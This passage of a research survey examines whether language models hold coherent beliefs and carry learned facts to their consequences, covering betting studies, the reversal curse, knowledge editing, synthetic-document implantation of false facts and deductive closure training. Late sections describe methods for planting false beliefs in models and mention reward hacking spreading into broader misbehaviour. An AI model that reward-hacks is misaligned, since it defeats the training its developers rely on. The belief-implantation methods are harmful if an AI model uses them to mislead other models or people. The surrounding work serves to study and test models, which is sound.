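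Smolin and Wilder's predictions are the strongest evidence for shared beliefs. They matter most to philosophers who hold that a system has certain beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it has them and is rational. Smolin and Wilder take this formulation from Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman. The small discrepancies that Yamin and colleagues found in the stronger models are compatible with this view, because people's beliefs are not perfectly coherent either. Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein likewise argue in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) that coherence comes in degrees and that humans have enough of it for talk of belief to be fruitful.

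The bets on the wrong side are the clearest evidence for separate processes. Some of them could be close calls, since a model that gives an event a probability of 0.46 when the market probability is 0.45 may easily estimate less than 0.45 the next time. But even with such random variation, a model should bet in line with its own estimate at least half the time, and the GPT models often did worse than that. The moves into known walls also support separate processes, though there are only three.

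Differences between the models explain part of the conflict. Pal and colleagues used models from 2024 and 2025, while Smolin and Wilder's nine included GPT-5.6 Terra, and the weaker models in their study also behaved less predictably. The studies also used different measures. A ranking of patients by risk can be right even if every stated probability is too low, whereas the side of a bet depends on whether the probability is above or below a particular price. Together, the studies support describing the strongest models as having beliefs about a single uncertain event, at least in one-off decisions where they can reason first. A weaker model, or one that has to act at once, may not do what its answers suggest. Fragmentation is compatible with both results, because two kinds of task can draw on nearly the same probabilities in one model and very different ones in another.

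Neither description settles whether a model acts on the consequences of what it accepts. A tester could extend Smolin and Wilder's method to check this by inferring the model's degrees of belief in p, the museum rule and q, each from many prompts. If these were 0.90, 0.95 and 0.70, each might predict the model's choices very well, and the model would then have beliefs in the predictive sense. But it would still have missed an obvious consequence of them, because its degree of belief in q should be at least 0.85.

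### Reasoning before acting

Written reasoning can make a model's statements and decisions agree because both can depend on the same text. Okcu and colleagues tested this by giving gpt-oss-20b the grid from one decision and the beginning of its reasoning from another. When they forced a move, the model gave an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that the borrowed reasoning had led to, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had originally made on the grid it was shown. Adding one sentence claiming that the model's second choice was correct made that move its first choice in most cases. This happened every time when the model had given the move it eventually made a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5 per cent of cases when that probability was 0.95 or more. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in 9.6 per cent of cases.

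Some of the text has less influence on the decision. The preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. When the model announced its choice, its preference had almost always settled already, typically more than 500 tokens earlier. A tester who reads the reasoning to learn when the model drew a conclusion may therefore place that moment too late.

More reasoning does not always improve agreement. In the study by Yamin and colleagues, GPT-5's heart-disease decisions reduced the prediction error by 18.4 per cent with minimal reasoning and 9.9 per cent with high reasoning, so the stated probabilities left out less when the model reasoned more. On the other three tasks, the reduction was slightly larger with high reasoning. Smolin and Wilder instructed the models to give their reasoning before answering, so their results do not show how predictable the models would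 be if they had to answer immediately.

Reasoning can also change the belief itself. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about the same case several times, then asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers on a given case came from which piece of reasoning the model had in its context. Answers also generally predicted one another better when they followed the same reasoning. When a statement and a choice from separate sessions disagree, the model may have reached a different conclusion in each session and acted on it.

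Putting both questions in one session would avoid this, but the model could then read its stated probability and make its decision match. Smolin and Wilder's design avoids that problem. They let the model reason without asking it for a number, then copied that reasoning into separate sessions. For the museum, a tester could have the model think about the tourist's Monday, copy the text, and ask for the probability of q in one copy and for an itinerary in the other. If the model then gives q a probability of 0.88 and still sends the tourist to the museum, differences in the written reasoning cannot explain the mismatch.

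## Whether facts learned in training reach their consequences

When the model planned the tourist's Monday, the museum rule was in its context. Suppose the developer instead trains the rule into the weights, using a few hundred sentences that say the museum closes on Mondays. Training makes "Mondays" a more probable continuation of "the museum closes on", but it does not directly raise the probability of sentences that the rule implies, such as "a visitor who comes on Monday will find the doors locked". Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, point out that ordinary training raises the probability of the statements in the training text, but not necessarily that of their consequences. The model has access to a rule in the prompt while it computes its answer, whereas a rule in the weights helps only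 if the question causes the model to recall it. This is also why models had trouble combining two invented facts from separate training documents.

Training a model on one new fact allows a controlled test of whether it draws the fact's consequences. Few people outside the developer know what text a model has learned from, but the experimenter knows which fact she added. The model's answers before this training serve as the baseline.

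### Turning a fact round

If Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*, then the director of *A Journey Through Time* is Daphne Barrington. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, tested whether models make this inference about facts they learn in training. They had GPT-4 invent celebrities and wrote 30 paraphrases of each fact. For one group of 30 facts the name always came first, and for another the description did. A third group appeared in both orders, to give the model a chance to learn that facts can be turned round. These are the accuracies of the largest GPT-3 model, in per cent:

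| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |

The 50.0 is lower partly because a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name. For facts given in training with the name first, Berglund and colleagues also compared the probability of the correct name, given the description, with that of a random name from the training set, and found no detectable difference. Lowering the threshold for accepting an answer would therefore not have helped, because training had not made the correct name detectably more likely. A larger dataset and other models gave the same result. GPT-4 makes the inference easily when the original sentence is in its prompt, so the failure does not come from a general inability to make the inference.

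A similar asymmetry appears with real facts. Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, which gave them 1,573 child-parent pairs. When they named the parent in each pair and asked for the child, it succeeded 33 per cent of the time, even with ten attempts per question. This evidence is weaker, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often the training text stated these relationships in each direction.

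The claim that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A" needs qualifying, because the second statement does not always follow from the first. For example, "Daphne Barrington is a director" does not imply that a director is always Daphne Barrington. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore defines the test by inverse relations, such as "is the mother of" and "is a child of". A test that only swaps the words can end up measuring whether a model infers reversals that don't follow.

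A proof in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) offers an explanation, though for a much simplified model. In that model, one block of weights maps A to B and another maps B to A. Training only on facts stated from A to B leaves the second block at zero, so the model scores the right answer to a reversed question no higher than the wrong ones. This matches the lack of a difference in probability.

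Other training methods do produce correct reversed answers. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) train models on every text a second time with the word order reversed, but keep chosen strings such as names intact. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80 per cent accuracy on one reversal task for GLM, a model that learns by filling gaps in text, compared with 0 per cent for Llama. A new training method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 percentage points.

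It is doubtful whether any of this is inference. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared training methods on four reversal benchmarks. Models that learned "A is B" could reverse it to "B is A" only if the training made them predict A as well as B, and their internal activity suggested that they stored the two directions separately. If so, the training teaches the reversed statement as a second fact. A tester would find both statements in the model's closure, although the model had derived neither from the other.

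### Facts that depend on an edited fact

Developers sometimes want to change a single fact without retraining a model. Editing methods such as ROME and MEMIT do this by making a small, targeted change to the weights. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a benchmark called RippleEdits to check what else changes. One of their edits gives the musician Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe. It should have these effects:

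- **Logical generalisation:** Nicholas's siblings now include Prince.
- **Composition after the edit:** The professions of Prince's siblings now include Nicholas's.
- **Composition before the edit:** The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, now include Nicholas.
- **Aliases:** Prince Roger Nelson has the same new brother.
- **Preservation:** Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sister.
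- **Specificity:** Prince's mother is still the same person.

To make the results easier to interpret, Cohen and colleagues counted only edits after which the model gave the new answer when asked directly. They also required the model to be able to supply the other facts before the edit, so that it could not fail a question about Nicholas's profession merely because it lacked information about him.

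The editing methods averaged between 38 and 66 per cent across the six criteria. On GPT-2, three methods got 27 to 39 per cent of the logical generalisations right and 14 to 39 per cent of the two kinds of composition. They scored 34 to 39 per cent on specificity, which measures whether facts that the edit shouldn't affect stay the same. The model had known these facts before the edit, so more than 60 per cent of them had changed. Some apparent failures of inference may therefore be damage from the edit.

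After edits with ROME, GPT-J also did worse on popular subjects, drawing 5.5 per cent of the logical generalisations, compared with 53.8 per cent for randomly chosen subjects. An edit about a famous person affects more of the model's other knowledge, so the model has more chances to make mistakes.

Putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", outperformed ROME by more than 10 points for GPT-NeoX and by 29 for the 7B LLaMA model. Even with the fact in the prompt, GPT-3 answered only 31 to 69 per cent of the logical questions correctly, depending on the set of facts. In a sample of its responses to these questions, it declined to answer about half the time. When LLaMA failed after a ROME edit, it repeated the old answer in 20.5 per cent of cases, said something like "unknown" in 45 per cent and gave a new wrong answer in the rest.

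These models are old, but newer editing methods have not solved the problem. They do less damage, but the edits don't reach many more of their consequences. *SUIT* (2025) tested three methods on 100 edits about popular subjects. The edited models drew between 19 and 26 per cent of the logical generalisations and answered no questions of the Paisley Park kind correctly. Two of the methods, AlphaEdit and SUIT, had perfect scores for aliases and preservation.

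Small differences between methods mean little on this benchmark. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) warns that each method is scored only on its successful edits, whose number ranged from 18 to 99 out of 100 in that study. A method that succeeds only with easy edits can therefore look better at drawing consequences. When both conditions were compared on the same edits, the difference in logical generalisation vanished, although only eight or nine edits were left.

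Changes can also spread between facts that have no logical connection. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) distinguishes effects on other facts about the same subject from effects on seemingly unrelated facts whose internal representations are close together. A test that covers only Prince's family would miss the effects on seemingly unrelated facts.

### Facts implanted with synthetic documents

Synthetic document finetuning gives a model more information than an edit to one sentence does. It trains the model on thousands of generated articles, textbook passages and other texts that treat a false claim as true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Believe It or Not* to implant 24 false facts, one at a time, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. They trained on 40,000 documents per fact, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. For comparison, they also tried AlphaEdit and prompting, where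 they stated each fact in the most effective of 20 persuasive prompts.

One implanted fact was that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of the usual 350 °F. The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment. The budget depends on how long ovens last, which depends on how hot they get. Another language model judged whether each answer fit the false fact or the true one, and the researchers left out answers that did not clearly fit either.

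Training the model on the documents or stating the false fact in the prompt usually led it to use the fact in such tasks, while AlphaEdit mostly failed. When the researchers told the model that it had learned something false and should reason from first principles, or had a second model argue against the fact for four turns, models with the fact in the prompt often gave it up. Models trained on documents usually kept it, except when it contradicted basic science or history. Longer reasoning, tested up to about 1,200 tokens with Qwen3-32B, hardly weakened the implanted beliefs.

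Some beliefs appeared in one task but not in another. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. This looks like fragmentation, where the model has different information available when it solves problems than when it looks for errors.

The distant questions are imperfect tests of inference. Slocum and colleagues generated the documents from a long description of a world in which the claim is true, and that description included some of the claim's implications. A model might have read that bakeries at 450 °F need special safety rules, in which case it only had to remember that consequence.

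Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, come closer to ruling this out. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about up to 10,000 false facts. Each document began with the relevant fact in a special tag. They then put a new false fact in the tag, one the model had read no documents about, so it had to work out the implications itself. On simple questions, the share of answers that treated the new fact as the model's own knowledge rose from 0.09 before training to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000.

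An answer counted as a failure if it cited the tag or the prompt as its source, and the original model almost always did this when it answered in line with a fact. The 0.09 therefore does not mean that the original model ignored the fact. The increase mostly measures whether the model presents a fact as its own, rather than whether it draws the fact's consequences.

For most kinds of fact, the model trained on many facts reasoned from the tag about as often as models trained on documents about that fact alone, on causal questions and on rough estimates, but it resisted challenges less well. Training on a single fact, however, blurred the model's distinction between real and fictional things, while the model trained on many facts kept most of that distinction. The new facts here came from the same generator as the training facts, and the trend was weaker on false facts from two public datasets.

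A model could act as if a claim were true while representing it as false. Behaviour alone cannot rule this out, so both studies also looked inside the models. Slocum and colleagues found that ordinary probes for truth classified most implanted facts as true. But a probe trained specifically to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements caught most of the falsehoods, missing mainly claims about recent events. They caution that a detectable difference need not mean disbelief, because synthetic documents have a recognisable style. Sutradhar and Roger measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the model's internal states. The words appeared when the original model processed a false fact in the tag, but much less strongly when the trained model did.

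Training a model on a new fact can have effects that the fact does not imply. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that training a model on claims it takes to be false can lead to misalignment, meaning behaviour its developers did not intend. The degree of misalignment differed between two versions of the training that had the same central claims. One version only told the model to give the false answer, while the other described the alternative world and what had followed from the false event.

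Beliefs learned in training can also fail to change behaviour they ought to affect. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in the way training scores a model, and a model that learns to do it may begin to misbehave in other ways. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes an attempt to prevent this by training Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents which say that reward hacking helps developers find and fix weaknesses. A model that accepted this would have less reason to treat its own hacking as a sign of bad intentions, but the misbehaviour still spread beyond reward hacking.

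### Inferring a rule from scattered examples

In the experiments so far, the premise was stated explicitly. A harder test spreads it over thousands of training examples, none of which states it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 to predict distances between known cities and "City 50337", which was Paris. One distance places City 50337 somewhere on a circle around a known city. A second distance narrows this to at most two points, and a third normally identifies the right one. The researchers added noise to the distances, so in practice the model had to combine many of them.

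The researchers did this for five hidden cities at once, with 5,045 examples for each, and used only known cities at least 2,000 km away. They then asked the trained models which country City 50337 is in and what people eat there. As a baseline, they measured the probability the models gave to the same correct answer when asked about one of the other hidden cities. A model that had only learned to name large cities would give that answer the same probability in both cases. The trained models consistently gave the correct answers more probability than the baseline, without written reasoning or examples in the prompt.

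GPT-3.5 passed similar tests on four other tasks, including estimating the bias of a coin from single tosses and defining a function from pairs of inputs and outputs. GPT-4 did better on the tasks where the researchers tested both models. Performance was unreliable, though, and GPT-3.5 never learned some of the functions.

GPT-3.5 did worse with 10 to 200 of the same examples in the prompt than it did after training, and it essentially failed on three tasks. Models usually do better with information in the prompt than with information learned in training, so this result is the reverse of the usual one. The comparison is uneven, because training used thousands of examples and the researchers did not let the model reason in writing about the examples in the prompt. But going from 10 examples to 200 hardly helped, so the number of examples alone probably does not explain the gap.

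A model can define a function it has seen only in examples, and even compute its inverse, but cannot reverse a sentence about Daphne Barrington. One possible explanation is that, in the successful cases, training linked a new name to something the model had already learned. Once the model treats "City 50337" as Paris, it can use everything it learned about Paris, and once it has identified a function as x + 14, it can use what it learned about undoing addition. Its earlier training included nothing that would link an invented film to its invented director.

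Later studies extended the result to the model's own behaviour. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) groups that result with work by Betley and colleagues, who found that models trained on examples of a behaviour can describe the behaviour, even though none of the examples describes it.

### Training on deduced consequences

If training does not carry a fact to its consequences, one can work them out first and train on them too. Akyürek and colleagues call this deductive closure training. The model whose weights they adjust, Llama-2-7B, also does the deducing, in four steps:

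1. Start with some statements, called seeds. They may come from a trusted source or from the model itself.
2. Prompt the model to write statements that follow from each seed, and others that contradict it. An optional check removes those the model does not confirm.
3. Ask the model how probable each statement is by itself, and choose the most probable way of labelling them all true or false that respects the implications and contradictions.
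4. Train the model on the statements labelled true.

The third step resolves contradictions. In an invented example, the model produces the seed "the museum is open every day" and two related statements:

| Statement | Relation to the seed | Probability of being true |
|---|---|---|
| The museum is open every day | seed | 0.6 |
| The museum is open on Mondays | follows from it | 0.3 |
| The museum closes one day a week | contradicts it | 0.8 |

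If the seed is true, the second statement must be true and the third false, so the score is 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.036. If the seed is false, the other two can take their more probable values, and the score is 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.224. The method therefore rejects the seed, even though the model gave it a 0.6 probability of being true, and trains on "the museum closes one day a week". When the seed is a deliberate update, the method fixes it as true and discards whatever conflicts with it.

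The method does not guarantee consistency, because its constraints connect each statement only to the seed. In the example, "the museum closes only on Mondays" and "the museum closes only on Tuesdays" both contradict the seed, so once the seed is false, the method can keep both.

Akyürek and colleagues prove that a simple version of the method improves the model's answer to a question if its answers to the seed questions are accurate enough and seeing a correct one raises its chance of being right by enough. For example, if the seed answers are right at least 80 per cent of the time and the model's chance of answering the question correctly is 0.40, a correct seed answer must raise that chance, on average, to at least 0.40/0.8 = 0.50. This increase is needed to make up for the cases in which the seed answer is wrong.

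The largest improvements were on tests of consequences. The table gives accuracies in per cent. The multi-step questions come from the MQuAKE benchmark and depend on facts that the training had changed.

| Test | Training on the facts alone | Adding deduced consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the child after learning who the parent is | 2.2 | 48.3 |
| Naming the person after learning the description second | 3.7 | 10.7 |
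| Giving the description after learning the name second | 3.0 | 15.7 |
| Multi-step questions after 10 changed facts | 0.7 | 30.0 |
| Multi-step questions after 1,000 changed facts | 4.1 | 15.4 |

For the multi-step questions, the model also had to recall related facts before drawing conclusions. For example, if the new fact is that Rishi Sunak is prime minister, the model can recall whom he married and conclude who the prime minister's wife is. Drawing implications from the new fact alone helped less.

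The benefit of deduction is less certain on ordinary fact-checking. When the model wrote its own seeds, the full method raised its accuracy from 71.7 to 83.5 per cent, but training only on the seeds it considered probable raised it to 80.0, which is not clearly worse. The results for consistency were similar. Before training, the model called both statements true in 34.4 per cent of pairs that could not both be true. This fell to 19.2 per cent with the full method and 20.4 with the seeds alone.

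The method enlarges a model's closure by storing conclusions ahead of time, so Harman's point about clutter applies to it. Akyürek and colleagues added only one layer of consequences, and each further layer would multiply the training text. The consequences anyone will need are also hard to predict. Dragonevskiy's training against a bettor avoids writing out consequences, but a bettor can find conflicts only among the statements it is given.

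### Which old beliefs should change

All these tests assume that the experimenter knows which answers should change, but logic does not always determine this. If the tourist reports that the museum is open after all, the model could revise the date, reject the closing rule, or treat today as an exception, and each change has different consequences for the rest of his week.

The best-known theory of belief revision, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985, requires the revised beliefs to be consistent. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) notes that the theory's followers advise giving up the beliefs with the least explanatory power and informational value, but have not agreed on how to measure these qualities. The theory also assumes that agents are logically omniscient, meaning that they believe everything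 that follows from their beliefs.

A benchmark can easily accept only one of several reasonable answers. In one RippleEdits example, an edit makes Nicholas Carminowe the brother of Prince, and the benchmark requires that Prince's mother stay the same. But full brothers have the same mother, so if these two are full brothers, at least one of them must have a different mother from the one on record. Cohen and colleagues also give a rule for inferring a person's mother from a sibling's, and applied to Prince, it would replace his mother with Nicholas's. If the two are half-brothers, both recorded mothers can stay the same. A model that chose differently from the benchmark would lose marks without having reasoned badly.

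Hase and colleagues list twelve problems of this kind. If Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau were compatriots, both might be American or both Canadian, and it is unclear what probability a model should assign to each. If the moon were made of cheese, the Apollo missions would presumably have brought some back, or someone would have lied about what they brought back. Nobody can list the correct consequences of such assumptions. An edit such as "the Space Needle is in London" also comes without a source, so a reasonable agent could not tell whether to believe it.

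Slocum and colleagues make the expected answers clearer by describing a whole world instead of changing one sentence. For example, their description of a world where gravity follows an inverse cube law can specify whether the length of the year changes. But this also puts some of those answers in the training text.

Probabilities give a more exact standard, at least in an artificial world. Hase and colleagues trained a small, 83-million-weight model on invented records of where people had studied, their occupations and similar facts. They then changed where someone had studied and computed how a Bayesian agent with the same records would revise that person's probable occupation. To use invented numbers, suppose that 70 per cent of school A's graduates are politicians and 10 per cent of school B's are. If the edit raises the probability that the person studied at school A from 0.05 to 0.95,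 and lowers the probability for school B from 0.95 to 0.05, the probability that the person is a politician should rise from 0.13 to 0.67.

After the edits, the model gave the new school in every case. But when an edit changed the Bayesian agent's best answer to the related question, the model's best answer matched it only 1 per cent of the time. The average error in the model's probabilities for these answers rose from 0.34 before the edit to 0.59 afterwards. Even before the edits, the model had not properly learned words such as "not" and "or", so a larger model might do better. The Bayesian agent's answers also depend on choices by the researchers, who decided that occupation depends on education and how much evidence each edit should count as.

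A language model may also have no single set of beliefs to revise. If it imitates the many people who wrote its training text, an edit may change what it writes when imitating one of them but not the others. Hase and colleagues think that later training for truthful answers pushes models towards one view of the world, but they consider the extent of this effect an open question.

A tester can avoid choosing a correct revision by accepting any answers that are consistent with each other. She still has to decide how much of the old knowledge a good revision should keep, because otherwise a model that answered "unknown" to every question about Prince's family would pass.
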